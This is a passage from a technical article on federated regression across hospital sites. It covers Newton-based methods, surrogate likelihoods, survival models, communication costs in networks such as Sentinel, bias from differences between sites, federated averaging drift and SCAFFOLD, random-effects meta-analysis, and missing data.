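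Newton's method has recovered the pooled answer, but that answer describes neither hospital. The 95% interval around the pooled rate, 5.9% to 10.7%, excludes both hospitals' true rates of 30% and 2.5%. Convergence shows only that the total score has reached zero, which happens here because a surplus of 22 events at one hospital cancels a deficit of 22 at the other. A coordinator can detect this from the hospitals' separate scores but not from the total alone.

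### When the updates fail

Newton's method cannot converge to a finite estimate if nobody at any site had the event. The score is then $-np$ and the information $np(1-p)$, so each update lowers $\beta$ by $1/(1-p)$. That is about 1 once $p$ is small, and the estimate keeps falling for as long as the coordinator continues. A single coefficient also diverges when a predictor perfectly divides the patients with the outcome from those without it, which statisticians call *separation*. Software typically stops after a preset number of rounds, so the final value depends on that limit.

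Separation at one site does no harm if the combined data are free of it. If the combined data also show separation, a pooled analysis would fail in the same way as the federated one, so the federated method is no less faithful to the pooled answer. The coordinator can then add a small penalty on large coefficients to keep the estimates finite. The penalty depends only on the coefficients, so the sites do not have to send anything more.

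A poor starting value can also make the fit fail even when the pooled answer exists. In the two-hospital example, a coordinator who starts at $\beta=2$, a rate of 88%, gets −5.6 after one round, 15.8 after two and about −6.4 million after three. The log-likelihood curve is nearly straight far from its peak, so the parabola drawn there is very wide and its peak lies far beyond the true one. The plain update therefore does not work from every starting value, although Camirand Lemyre and colleagues write that any will work with enough rounds. The usual safeguard is for each site to send the value of its log-likelihood as well. If the total has fallen since the last round, the coordinator goes back and takes a shorter step, which requires another round.

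These failures didn't arise in the tests of GLORE. Wu and colleagues simulated 100 data sets of 1,000 patients with nine predictors and split each between two sites. In every run, the coefficients were stable to six decimal places after six rounds, and they differed from the pooled fit only by rounding error, around the sixteenth decimal place. Fitting the model took seven rounds on the records of 1,253 patients from a study of heart attacks and twelve on those of 141 patients with two cancer markers. Since the algebra guarantees agreement with the pooled fit, these tests mainly confirm that the software works and show how many rounds to expect.

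### Survival data and WebDISCO

WebDISCO, a web service that Lu and colleagues described in 2015, extends the approach to Cox models. These need more care because the log-likelihood (strictly a partial likelihood, which leaves the baseline hazard out) does not split neatly between sites. It is

$$\ell(\beta)=\sum_{i:\ \text{event}}\Big[x_i^\top\beta-\log\sum_{j\in R(t_i)}e^{x_j^\top\beta}\Big],$$

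where $R(t_i)$ is everyone still under observation when patient $i$ has the event, at any site. The logarithm of a sum over several sites is not a sum of separate logarithms. But the sum inside the logarithm does split by site, as do its derivatives. For each event time, every site can therefore send its share of these sums, and the coordinator can assemble the exact score and information matrix.

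The sites first have to agree on a list of event times, and their messages grow with the length of that list. They can avoid both if the model gives each site its own baseline hazard, the rate of events over time for a patient whose predictors are all zero. Each patient is then compared only with others at the same site, so the log-likelihood is again a sum over sites. But as in the length-of-stay example, separate baselines can change the coefficients.

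### One site's likelihood as a stand-in

Newton's method uses every site's information matrix in every round. Jordan, Lee and Yang (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Distributed Statistical Inference*, published in a journal in 2019, showed that one site's data can often stand in for the curvature, so that the others need to send only their score vectors. Let $\ell_1$ be the log-likelihood per record at this lead site, $\ell$ the log-likelihood per record across all sites, and $\bar\theta$ the current estimate. The lead site maximises a *surrogate likelihood*:

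$$\tilde\ell(\theta)=\ell_1(\theta)+\theta^\top\left[\nabla\ell(\bar\theta)-\nabla\ell_1(\bar\theta)\right].$$

Here $\nabla$ is the first derivative, so the bracket is the pooled score minus the lead site's score. Adding it gives the surrogate the correct pooled slope at $\bar\theta$, but its curvature still comes from the lead site.

If $\hat\theta$ is the pooled estimate and each site has $n$ records, then with high probability each round shrinks the error by at least

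$$\|\theta^{(t+1)}-\hat\theta\|\le\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\,\|\theta^{(t)}-\hat\theta\|,$$

provided the starting value is reasonably close. The constant $C$ does not depend on the number of sites or records. If it were 1, sites with 400 records each would reduce the error twentyfold per round. This is slower than Newton's method near the solution, but the messages are much shorter when there are many parameters.

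If the method of Jordan and colleagues starts from an estimate as accurate as one site's own, it needs at most $\log K/\log n$ rounds, rounded up, to reduce the error to the size of the pooled analysis's own sampling error. Here $K$ is the number of sites and $n$ is the number of records at each site. One round is enough when each site has more records than there are sites. According to *Simultaneous Inference for Massive Data* (2020), the method still converges when there are more sites than records per site, if the coordinator allows enough rounds. Adding rounds does not correct the bias of plain averaging.

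The proof assumes that all sites sample the same population. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ measures how far the lead site's information matrix is likely to be from the pooled one when the two differ only by chance. In logistic regression, this matrix depends on the predictors and the coefficients but not on which patients had the outcome. The two hospitals with rates of 30% and 2.5% have no predictors in their model, so they have the same information per patient at any $\beta$. The surrogate likelihood therefore reaches the pooled rate of 8.0% in one round, whichever hospital leads and whatever the starting value of $\beta$.

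Differences in the predictors are more dangerous. In the earlier length-of-stay example, patients at Hospital 1 had 0 to 2 chronic conditions, those at Hospital 2 had 2 to 4, and the pooled slope was 2 days per condition. If Hospital 1 leads and starts from its own slope of 1, the surrogate gives a slope of 6 after one round and −11.5 after two, and the error keeps growing. Larger samples do not help, since a thousand copies of each patient would produce the same sequence. Linear regression has an exact summary and doesn't need a surrogate, but the error can grow in the same way in models that lack one. Before trusting the result, the coordinator should check that the total score is shrinking, which takes another round.

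Camirand Lemyre and colleagues adapted the method to sites of different sizes with different predictors. They analysed a single correction starting from an average of site estimates, because the error distribution changes after each repetition when sites differ. Their confidence intervals require every site to send its information matrix. The coordinator can then compute a full Newton update, so the surrogate no longer saves much communication.

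### ODAL and its successors

Duan and colleagues applied the surrogate likelihood to hospital records in 2020 with ODAL (one-shot distributed algorithm for logistic regression). *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space*, a 2026 review, credits ODAL with starting a family of methods that exchange fewer partial results than GLORE. The surrogate likelihood suits hospital research because a study's lead investigators usually have full access to their own hospital's records.

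*Advancing Interpretable Regression Analysis for Binary Data* describes a later member of the family, ODAP-B, which estimates relative risks instead of odds ratios. Each site sends an initial estimate and its variance to the coordinator, which returns the weighted average of the estimates. The sites then send the lead site the first and second derivatives at that value, and the lead site maximises the surrogate. The developers call ODAP-B one-shot, but it takes two rounds if one counts the exchange of initial estimates. A study could skip that round by starting from the lead site's own estimate, which will usually be less accurate than the average.

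Including second derivatives corrects the curvature as well as the slope, so the lead site's data are used to approximate only the third and higher derivatives. This should reduce the problem caused by predictors that differ between sites, but each site must send as much information per message as in Newton's method. ODACH, the one-shot survival method mentioned earlier, also builds on such an expansion. The same research group has made a version for counts with many zeros, according to *An efficient and accurate distributed learning algorithm*.

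*A selective review on calibration information from similar studies* (2021) describes another extension, which changes the correction. It gives each site its own nuisance parameters, such as a baseline rate, and reweights the score to allow for differences between the sites' distributions.

These methods, like Newton's method, keep a site in the analysis even if it has no cases. The starting average may leave that site out, but the site still sends its derivatives in the next round.

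### Hazard differences in one or three rounds

Some models need several rounds even though they require no repeated updating. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-efficient distributed hazard difference estimation for heterogeneous multi-site survival data*, estimate how much a risk factor adds to the event rate, where a Cox model estimates how much it multiplies it. The difference matters for decisions, since doubling a tiny risk may cause fewer deaths than raising a large one by a tenth. Their model for the event rate at time $t$ is

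$$\lambda(t\mid x)=\lambda_0(t)+\beta^\top x,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the baseline hazard and $\beta$ contains the hazard differences. The estimate has a direct formula, $\hat\beta=A^{-1}D$, much as in linear regression. To get $D$, each patient who has the event contributes the difference between their predictors and the average among everyone still at risk at that moment. The matrix $A$ adds up the squares and products of the same kind of difference over all patients at risk, weighted by how long they remain so.

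If the sites share one baseline, this average covers patients at every site, and no site can calculate it alone. The sites therefore need three rounds:

1. Each site sends its ordered list of observation times, and the coordinator merges the lists and returns the result.
2. For each time on the merged list, each site sends its number of patients at risk and the sums of their predictors. The coordinator returns the overall averages.
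3. Each site uses those averages to calculate its part of $A$ and $D$, which the coordinator adds.

If each site has its own baseline, the averages cover only its own patients, and one round is enough. The sites also don't have to send the observation times, which contain an entry for every patient. In both cases, the sites know in advance how many messages they will send, unlike in Newton's method.

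Wang and colleagues tested both versions on simulated data from five sites with 100 patients each, repeated 500 times. They ran one scenario with a common baseline and one with differing baselines.

| Method | Rounds | Bias, common baseline | Bias, different baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled analysis | – | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Shared-baseline version | 3 | 0.029 | 0.028 |
| Separate-baseline version | 1 | 0.030 | 0.024 |
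| Meta-analysis | 1 | 0.060 | 0.054 |

These figures are for the first of three coefficients, whose true value was 1. The three-round version matched the pooled analysis, and the one-round version was about as accurate, while meta-analysis had twice the bias. Assuming a shared baseline did no harm even though the baselines differed, because the simulated sites all drew their predictors from the same distribution, so a patient's predictors were unrelated to their site and its baseline. Predictors often differ between real hospitals, and a shared baseline could then bias the estimates.

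The researchers also applied the method to 47,778 emergency patients in the United States and Singapore. The combined analysis identified risk factors for death within 30 days that no single site had enough data to detect.

### Models with thousands of predictors

With 1,295 predictors, a site's information matrix has about 840,000 distinct entries, and Newton's method becomes cumbersome. Researchers predicting an outcome from this many diagnoses often use an *L1 penalty*, which grows with the absolute size of each coefficient and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The penalty has no derivative at zero, so the plain Newton update does not apply.

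Averaging the sites' coefficients would undo some of this selection, because a predictor that one site drops and another keeps would get a small nonzero coefficient. Federated dual averaging, an algorithm from Google, avoids this by averaging accumulated gradients instead and then applying the penalty, which restores the zeros. It uses only first derivatives, so each message is short but it needs many more rounds.

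Fridgeirsson and Reps (2025), in *Feasibility of Fully Data-Driven Federated Learning on Large Observational Health Data*, compared it with an ordinary pooled fit for the OHDSI research network. They split records from a Dutch primary care database into five equal parts to act as sites. The three tasks were to predict dementia within five years, lung cancer within three years and hospital readmission within 30 days. The first two had about 759,000 patients each and the third about 261,000. For each task, they tried a full set of about 1,300 predictors and a short list of about 63.

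They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Across twelve comparisons, the AUCs of the federated and pooled models never differed by more than 0.013, and the median difference was 0.002. Federated training took 6 to 83 times as long as pooled training. Using the short list of predictors cut the federated run time roughly tenfold and barely changed the model's accuracy.

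A small difference in AUC does not show that the method is lossless, since two models can rank patients almost identically with quite different coefficients. Similar rankings are good enough for prediction but not for estimating the effect of a drug. The test also favoured the method, because the five parts were alike by design and all ran on one computer, where exchanging messages took almost no time. Fridgeirsson and Reps do not report the number of rounds, which could affect the run time in a real network more than the calculations do.

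### What a round costs

The best timings come from Sentinel, the FDA's safety network. In *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks*, Her, Malenfant and colleagues (2020) fitted three models of weight loss after bariatric surgery to data from 5,452 patients at three Sentinel partners.

| Model | Rounds to converge | Average time per round | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
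| Linear | 2 | 92 seconds | 7 minutes |
| Logistic | 6 | 95 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Cox | 6 | 114 seconds | 17 minutes |

Linear regression used its second round only to calculate how well the model fit. Across the three models, moving files took 89% of the time in each round. The partners' calculations took about eight seconds and the coordinator's about four. More patients would therefore add little to the total time.

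The partners also sent their records to the coordinator for comparison, and the coefficients matched those from the pooled fit to at least ten decimal places. The AUC was 0.6591 instead of 0.6592 because the partners combined predicted risks in groups of six to protect patients' privacy. Unlike the models in the two-hospital example, these included a term for each partner. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of losing at least 20% of body weight were about twice as high at one partner as at another.

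Faster systems exist, such as SCANNER, a research network that runs GLORE. In a test cited by Her and colleagues, it took 27 seconds to fit a model to 10,000 records at three institutions. But SCANNER requires each site to install a virtual machine and open a connection through its firewall, and most Sentinel partners were unwilling to install new software. The slower system moves files through software they already had.

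A fit can finish in fifteen minutes only if nobody has to approve each file. *A Query Workflow Design to Perform Automatable Distributed Regression Analysis* (Her, Malenfant and colleagues, 2018) reports that six of Sentinel's partners were willing to automate the transfers, one needed approval from its technical board and eight refused. Most partners required or preferred the option to review every file before it moved. If a review takes one working day, a six-round fit takes more than a week, and staff at every site have to handle six sets of files. The researchers expected to need a manual phase at first to build trust, since partners could then see for themselves that the files contained only summaries.

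Every site also has to evaluate its derivatives at the same coefficients, so each round lasts until the slowest site replies. Suppose twelve sites each have a 95% chance of replying within a day, independently of one another. All twelve will reply in time in only 54% of rounds, and in six consecutive rounds about 2.5% of the time. Meeker, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *A System to Build Distributed Multivariate Models*, designed SCANNER to accept delayed as well as immediate replies, which gives sites time for review but does not remove the wait. If a site drops out, the sum that the coordinator is trying to maximise changes. In the Sentinel system as of 2018, all partners had to restart the iterations after an interruption.

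Before the first round, the sites have to make their data comparable, which can take far more work than the rounds themselves. In *Privacy-protecting, reliable response data discovery using COVID-19 patient observations*, Kim, Neumann and colleagues (2021) ran GLORE on 3,146 patients from eight health systems, and a central hub updated the coefficients automatically. But for each question the wider network of twelve systems took on, a lead site had to write the database query and work through problems with the other eleven one by one. Their checks found one site where 65% of patients appeared to be current smokers and another where some patients had more than one recorded death. A study needs these checks even if it uses a one-shot method.

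With Newton's method, however, researchers need a new series of rounds each time they revise their model, so comparing ten models at six rounds each takes 60 rounds. Each series also gives the coordinator more numbers about the same patients, which may reveal more about them. Linear regression doesn't need these extra rounds, because the coordinator can drop a predictor or compare several models using the totals it already has.

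A network that has approved automatic transfers has little reason to accept an approximation just to save four rounds of about 95 seconds. The eight Sentinel partners that refused automation would have to move every file by hand, so a method with one or two rounds may be their only practical choice.

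## Bias when hospitals differ

A federated method that reproduces the pooled analysis also reproduces its errors, many of which come from treating different hospitals as alike. Hospitals can differ in their patients, the baseline rate of the outcome, the effect under study and which records are incomplete. Some of these differences bias a single estimate for all hospitals, while others leave it correct but change what it describes.

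### Four kinds of difference

If one hospital has older patients than another but age raises the risk by the same factor at both, a model that includes age gives the right coefficients. A difference in patient mix causes bias mainly when the model assumes the wrong form for the relationship between a variable and the risk. For example, if a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, its slope depends on which ages each hospital contributes. Patient mix can also make approximations less accurate, such as the surrogate likelihood, which uses one site's data to represent the other sites.

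A difference in baseline rates is more dangerous. Suppose a treatment has no effect at either of two hospitals.

| | Treated | Events | Untreated | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Hospital B | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| Together | 500 | 85 (17%) | 500 | 40 (8%) |

A model with a shared baseline gives an odds ratio of 2.4, because the hospital with the higher risk also treats a larger share of its patients. Giving each hospital its own baseline removes this bias.

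If both hospitals treated the same share of patients, a shared baseline would not create an effect where none exists, but it would change what the odds ratio means. Suppose the hospitals are equally large, the risks without treatment are 50% and 5%, and treatment triples the odds at each. The odds ratio for the two hospitals combined is then only 2.1. Both numbers are correct, since 3 is the odds ratio for patients within each hospital and 2.1 is the odds ratio for the whole population with and without treatment.

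When the effect differs between hospitals, a single estimate for all of them is a weighted average, and the method determines the weights. Pooled regression gives the most weight to hospitals whose data give the most precise estimates of the effect, which may not be the hospitals that matter most for the decision. The estimate is valid as an average, but a reader would be wrong to take it as the effect at each hospital.

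Dropping incomplete records biases a regression when, among patients with the same predictors, the chance that a record is complete depends on the outcome. This could happen if staff complete the charts of patients who died. If a hospital skips a blood test in younger patients regardless of their later outcomes, the coefficients remain unbiased in a model that includes age. Hospitals can also measure the same outcome differently, which may look like a difference in baseline rates.

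### Removing the baselines

Estimating a separate baseline for each site works well when every site has many events, but it can cause bias when there are many small sites. In a logistic model with separate baselines, the log odds for patient $i$ at site $k$ are $\alpha_k+x_i^\top\beta$, where $\alpha_k$ is the site's baseline. As more small sites join, the number of baselines grows along with the data, and the errors in them distort the estimate of $\beta$. In the extreme case, with two patients per site, the estimated log odds ratio is twice the true value, so a true odds ratio of 2 appears as 4 however many sites take part.

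A *conditional likelihood* avoids estimating the baselines at all. Take two patients at the same site, exactly one of whom had the event. The probability that it was patient $i$ and not patient $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{\alpha_k+x_i^\top\beta}}{e^{\alpha_k+x_i^\top\beta}+e^{\alpha_k+x_j^\top\beta}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_i-x_j)^\top\beta}} .$$

The baseline cancels, so the analyst does not need to know it or assume how baselines vary between sites. Multiplying this probability over all such pairs gives a *pairwise* likelihood for $\beta$. A site with 10 cases among 1,000 patients has 9,900 pairs, which is manageable, whereas the full conditional likelihood sums over every way of choosing which 10 patients are the cases. The pairs overlap, so the standard errors need a correction.

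Anything constant within a site cancels along with the baseline, so the method cannot estimate a patient's absolute risk or the effect of a hospital's size. A site without events has no usable pairs and contributes nothing to the estimate.

### COVID-19 data from 230 sites

Tong, Luo and colleagues built a federated version of the pairwise method in *Distributed learning for heterogeneous clinical data with application to integrating COVID-19 data* (2022). As in ODAP-B, the sites exchange initial estimates and then send derivatives for a surrogate likelihood, but the method uses the pairwise likelihood in place of the usual one.

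They tested it on insurance claims for 14,215 patients hospitalised with COVID-19 and diagnosed before 29 June 2020. The patients came from 230 sites in 47 US states and had a mean age of 71. The predictors were age, sex, insurance type and the Charlson score, which summarises a patient's other illnesses. One insurer held all the records, so the researchers could compare both the new method and meta-analysis with a pairwise analysis of the pooled data.

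They defined three outcomes of increasing rarity, each combining death with a long stay.

| Outcome | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Died after more than 1 week in hospital | 843 | 5.9% |
| Died after more than 3 weeks | 234 | 1.6% |
| Died after more than 4 weeks | 124 | 0.9% |

For the rarest outcome, the new method had a relative bias below 9%, and the bias of meta-analysis was at least 10% higher. Meta-analysis also produced intervals that were far too narrow. Its interval for the Charlson score excluded an odds ratio of 1, which would suggest a real association, but the pooled interval included 1. The methods differed less for the more common outcomes.

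Simulations gave similar results. Tong and colleagues generated 5, 20 or 200 sites with 800 to 1,200 patients each and let the event rate vary between sites around a median of 20%, 5% or 0.5%. At event rates below 5%, the new method's relative bias was 30% smaller than that of meta-analysis.

The rarest outcome had only 124 cases across 230 sites, so at least 106 sites had none and could not produce their own estimates. These sites also add nothing to the pairwise likelihood, so the new method's advantage must come from better use of the sites that had a few cases.

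The study is better evidence about the method than about COVID-19. A patient who died on the third day counted as having none of the outcomes, and more than half of the 1,716 deaths did not meet even the broadest outcome definition. A risk factor that hastens death could therefore look protective. The researchers also warn that they did not adjust for other possible confounders. Their method allows only baselines to differ between hospitals, so if the effect of age also differed, the result would be an average across hospitals.

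### Opioid use disorder at five sites

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Multisite learning of high-dimensional heterogeneous data with applications to opioid use disorder*, dealt with differences in patient mix. They used the health records of patients with chronic pain who had received an opioid prescription at five sites in the OneFlorida research network. Each site supplied records for 1,000 patients who were later diagnosed with opioid use disorder and 2,000 who were not, for a total of 15,000 patients.

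The model was a logistic regression with 42 predictors and an L1 penalty to select among them. A lead site combined its own records with derivatives from the other four sites. The researchers compared ADAP1, which uses only first derivatives, with ADAP2, which also uses second derivatives. Distance here is the sum of squared differences from the pooled coefficients.

| Method | Distance from pooled fit | Coefficients within 20% of pooled |
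|---|---|---|
| Lead site alone | 2.72 | 25% |
| Average of site estimates | 0.88 | 40% |
| ADAP1 | 0.64 | 60% |
| ADAP2 | 0.24 | 73% |

The lead site's own fit and the average each gave three coefficients the wrong sign. ADAP2 also predicted the disorder in held-out patients almost as well as the pooled model.

The patient mix was fairly similar across these five sites, so simulations are a better test of the second derivatives. In one simulation, the lead site had the lowest average value of a predictor such as age, and the correlations between predictors also varied from site to site. The errors of ADAP1 and the lead site's own fit rose sharply, while ADAP2 remained accurate. Averaging selected variables poorly in another simulation, which had ten sites and 199 predictors, ten of them real and of moderate strength. It kept 76% of the irrelevant predictors, while the pooled fit and ADAP2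 each kept 16%.

Liu and colleagues used the same ratio of cases to controls at every site, which largely removed differences in the baseline rate. A third of the patients in the analysis had the disorder, so the study also provides little evidence about rare outcomes. Body mass index was missing for 52.3% of patients, and the researchers predicted it from the other variables. Their finding that overweight patients had a lower risk therefore rests partly on predicted values, and an analysis of the pooled records would have the same weakness.

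### Why federated averaging can settle on the wrong point

Newton's method needs a round for every step. *Federated averaging*, the standard algorithm for training neural networks across sites, saves rounds by letting each site take several steps towards its own best fit before the coordinator averages the results. When sites differ, these local steps can change the final answer.

Two sites and one parameter are enough to show this. Let the sites' losses (their negative log-likelihoods) be

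$$f_1(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\theta^2,\qquad f_2(\theta)=\tfrac92\,(\theta-1)^2 .$$

Site 1's best value is 0 and its curvature is 1, while Site 2's best value is 1 and its curvature is 9. The pooled optimum weights each site's best value by its curvature, which gives $(1\cdot0+9\cdot1)/10=0.9$. If each site instead fits its model fully and the coordinator takes the plain average of the two best values, the result is 0.5.

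In a local step, a site moves against its slope by a fraction $\gamma$, the step size. With $\gamma=0.1$, one step takes Site 1 a tenth of the way to its optimum and Site 2 nine tenths of the way. After $H$ steps they have covered $1-0.9^H$ and $1-0.1^H$ of the distance. The average stops changing where the two sites' movements cancel, at

$$\theta=\frac{1-0.1^H}{(1-0.9^H)+(1-0.1^H)} .$$

| Local steps per round | Final value |
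|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.839 |
| 5 | 0.709 |
| 10 | 0.606 |
| Until fully fitted | 0.500 |

With ten local steps per round, both sites start at 0.606, then Site 1 moves to 0.211 and Site 2 moves to 1. Their average is again 0.606, so further rounds change nothing. Site 2 nearly reaches its own optimum after one step, so additional steps mainly move Site 1 towards its own optimum, which lowers the average. This movement towards each site's own optimum is called *client drift*.

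Pathak and Wainwright (2020), in *FedSplit*, proved that federated averaging with more than one local step usually has the wrong stopping point, even if every site uses all of its records at every step. The same is true of FedProx, a variant that penalises sites for moving far from the shared value. Mangold, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation*, showed that for small steps the error is roughly proportional to $\gamma(H-1)$, where $\gamma$ is the step size and $H$ is the number of local steps. This leading term is zero if the sites have the same curvature or the same optimum.

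If the curvatures differ only because Site 2 has nine times as many patients, the coordinator can avoid the error by having each site use its loss per patient and weighting the average by the number of patients at each site. This does not help when the curvature per patient differs, for instance because a predictor varies more at one hospital.

Unequal numbers of local steps add another error, which smaller steps do not remove. According to *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization* (2020), the algorithm then weights each site's loss by the number of steps that site takes. If Site 1 takes nine steps for every one that Site 2 takes, the result approaches 0.5. A hospital with a faster computer could take more steps and so gain influence without anyone intending it.

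Drift does less harm in some applications. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) reports that on several datasets the sites' local updates nearly cancelled at the pooled optimum, so differences between sites hardly slowed convergence. In a simulation with 25 sites of 500 records each, *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx* (2021) found that both algorithms missed the pooled optimum but still had low estimation error. Drift matters little when it is small compared with the pooled estimate's sampling error. A study that reports a confidence interval would have to show that the drift is that small.

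### SCAFFOLD and later corrections

Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, which appeared at a conference in 2020, correct each local step for the difference between a site's slope and the average slope. Site $k$ keeps an estimate $c_k$ of its own slope, and the coordinator keeps the average $c$ of these. If $g_k(y)$ is the site's slope at its current value $y$, the local step is

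$$y\leftarrow y-\gamma\left[g_k(y)-c_k+c\right].$$

At the pooled optimum of 0.9, the slope is 0.9 at Site 1 and −0.9 at Site 2. Each site starts with $c_k=0$ and updates it after each round from how far its estimate moved. Once $c_k$ equals the slope at each site, the bracket is zero and neither estimate moves. With ten local steps per round and a starting estimate of 0, the first five rounds give 0.50, 0.72, 0.82, 0.86 and 0.88, and the estimate converges to 0.9.

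This is hardly faster than taking one uncorrected step per round, which halves the error each time. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, for quadratic losses like these, local steps save more rounds when the sites' curvatures are more alike. The curvatures here, 1 and 9, are very different. *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* (2026) gives sharper convergence rates for sites with similar curvatures. SCAFFOLD also doubles the size of each message compared with federated averaging, and sites have to store their corrections between rounds.

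SCAFFOLD's advantage over federated averaging grows with the accuracy required. Federated averaging can reduce its error by taking smaller steps, but it then needs about ten times as many rounds to cut the error tenfold. SCAFFOLD needs only a fixed number of additional rounds for each tenfold reduction. A later method, ProxSkip, needs even fewer when the loss curves much more in some directions than in others.

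SCAFFOLD can still be biased when sites estimate their slopes from random samples of their records, as is usual with neural networks. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) proved that the work each site must do falls in proportion to the number of sites, up to a limit, but that a small bias from the sampling noise remains. *Characterizing Client-Independent Stationary Bias for SCAFFOLD and FedAvg in Federated Learning* (Tang and Peng, 2026) calculated this bias for sites with identical losses. One part is proportional to $\gamma/N$, where $N$ is the number of sites, and is the same for SCAFFOLD and federated averaging. Another is proportional to $\gamma^2$ and does not shrink as sites join. With two local steps, this second part is 1.5 times as large for SCAFFOLD as for federated averaging, and with ten it is 1.63 times as large, because SCAFFOLD's stored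 corrections are also noisy. A hospital with a few thousand records can avoid this bias by calculating its slope exactly.

An alternative is to run federated averaging at two step sizes and extrapolate. In the two-site example with ten local steps, step sizes of 0.01 and 0.005 give estimates of 0.865 and 0.883. Doubling the second estimate and subtracting the first gives 0.901. Mangold and colleagues proposed this in 2024 partly because it also reduces the bias from sampling noise.

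### Random effects

The choice between 0.9 and 0.5 can also depend on what we want to estimate. If both sites are measuring one common effect and their estimates differ by chance, 0.9 makes the best use of the data. If the effect is actually 0 at one hospital and 1 at the other, 0.9 mostly reflects Site 2, and someone interested in the typical hospital might prefer 0.5. Federated averaging compromises between the two values based on the step size and the number of local steps, which are unrelated to what we want to estimate.

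A *random-effects model* bases the compromise on the data. It assumes that the sites' true effects $\theta_k$ vary around a mean $\mu$, and that each site's estimate varies around its own true effect:

$$\hat\theta_k\sim N(\theta_k,\,s_k^2),\qquad \theta_k\sim N(\mu,\,\tau^2).$$

Here $s_k$ is the standard error at site $k$ and $\tau^2$ is the variance between sites. The estimate of $\mu$ is an average weighted by $1/(s_k^2+\tau^2)$. In the two-site example, the variances $s_k^2$ are 1 and 1/9. The estimate is 0.9 if $\tau^2$ is 0, about 0.64 if $\tau^2$ is 1, and close to 0.5 if $\tau^2$ is very large.

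As the between-hospital variance $\tau^2$ grows, small hospitals gain weight relative to large ones. This is reasonable if each hospital is one example of how the effect can vary, but it also gives more influence to the hospitals where rare events cause the most bias. The coordinator should therefore correct the bias within each hospital before allowing for variation between hospitals.

### When there are only a few sites

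The standard method, which DerSimonian and Laird introduced in the 1980s, estimates $\tau^2$ and then treats the estimate as exact. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, note that the method's false positive rate is often wrong.

Suppose five large hospitals find that each additional chronic condition adds 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 days to a patient's stay, and that each estimate is almost exact for its own hospital. The mean is 1.0, the variance between hospitals is 0.20 and the standard error of the mean is $\sqrt{0.20/5}=0.20$. Because the variance is estimated from only five numbers, the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, from a $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom, and the interval runs from 0.44 to 1.56. The usual multiplier of 1.96 gives a narrower interval, from 0.61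 to 1.39. With five sites, intervals that use 1.96 contain the true mean only about 88% of the time.

The variance between sites is much less certain than the mean. With five sites, its 95% interval runs from about 0.36 to 8.3 times the estimate, or from 0.07 to 1.65 in this example. At the lower end, practically every hospital has a positive effect, while at the upper end more than a fifth have a negative one. Narrowing this range would require more sites, rather than more patients at the same five hospitals or more trials by each of five AI developers.

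The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method uses the $t$ multiplier and calculates the standard error from the observed scatter of the site estimates. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a tutorial from July 2026, recommends it over the standard method, which tends to underestimate $\tau^2$ when there are fewer than about ten studies. The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman interval can be implausibly narrow if a few estimates happen to lie close together. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a more cautious version that prevents this. Neither version adds much information about $\tau^2$.

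### The average hospital and the next one

A confidence interval for $\mu$ describes how well the data determine the average. It does not describe how much hospitals vary, although, as *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* points out, readers sometimes take it that way. A sixth hospital that wants to know what to expect needs a *prediction interval*. The usual formula, which *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* examines, is

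$$\hat\mu\pm t_{K-2}\sqrt{\hat\tau^2+\mathrm{SE}(\hat\mu)^2},$$

where $K$ is the number of sites. For the five hospitals, the multiplier is 3.18 and the interval runs from −0.56 to 2.56 days. The average effect is clearly positive, but the data do not rule out a negative effect at the next hospital.

Adding sites narrows the confidence interval towards a single point, but the prediction interval stops narrowing once $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ are estimated precisely, because the hospitals still differ.

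The formula assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, which five sites are too few to check. It also assumes that the new hospital is similar enough to the others to have belonged in the study, a condition that *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* formalises as *exchangeability*. Five teaching hospitals may be a poor guide to a rural clinic. The 95% is an average over many repetitions of the whole analysis, according to *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, so any one interval may cover considerably more or less than 95% of the true distribution.

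### Different hospitals with missing data

Most federated methods assume complete records. *Federated Learning with Incomplete Data* (Vazquez, Shen and colleagues, May 2026) sets out when sites can drop incomplete records and what they can do otherwise.

Dropping incomplete records is valid if, at every site, the probability that a record is complete does not depend on the outcome once the predictors are taken into account. The reasons for missing data can differ from site to site. They can even depend on the missing value itself, as when doctors tend not to record a normal test result. This kind of missingness does not always cause bias, although many analysts assume it does.

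If completeness does depend on the outcome, sites can use *inverse probability weighting*, which gives more weight to complete records of a kind that is often incomplete. A complete record that had a 25% chance of being complete counts four times, for itself and three similar incomplete records. The method requires a correct model of these chances, and a small hospital may have too little data to build one.

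In Vazquez and colleagues' method, each participating hospital fits a model that predicts which of its records are complete and shares the coefficients. Every hospital then applies all the shared models to its own patients and finds the combination that best predicts which of its records are complete. Using that combination, it weights each complete record by the inverse of its predicted probability of being complete, and sends weighted totals to the coordinator. The method is *multiply robust*, meaning the estimate converges on the true value if, for each hospital, at least one of the shared models is correct, even if another hospital supplied it.

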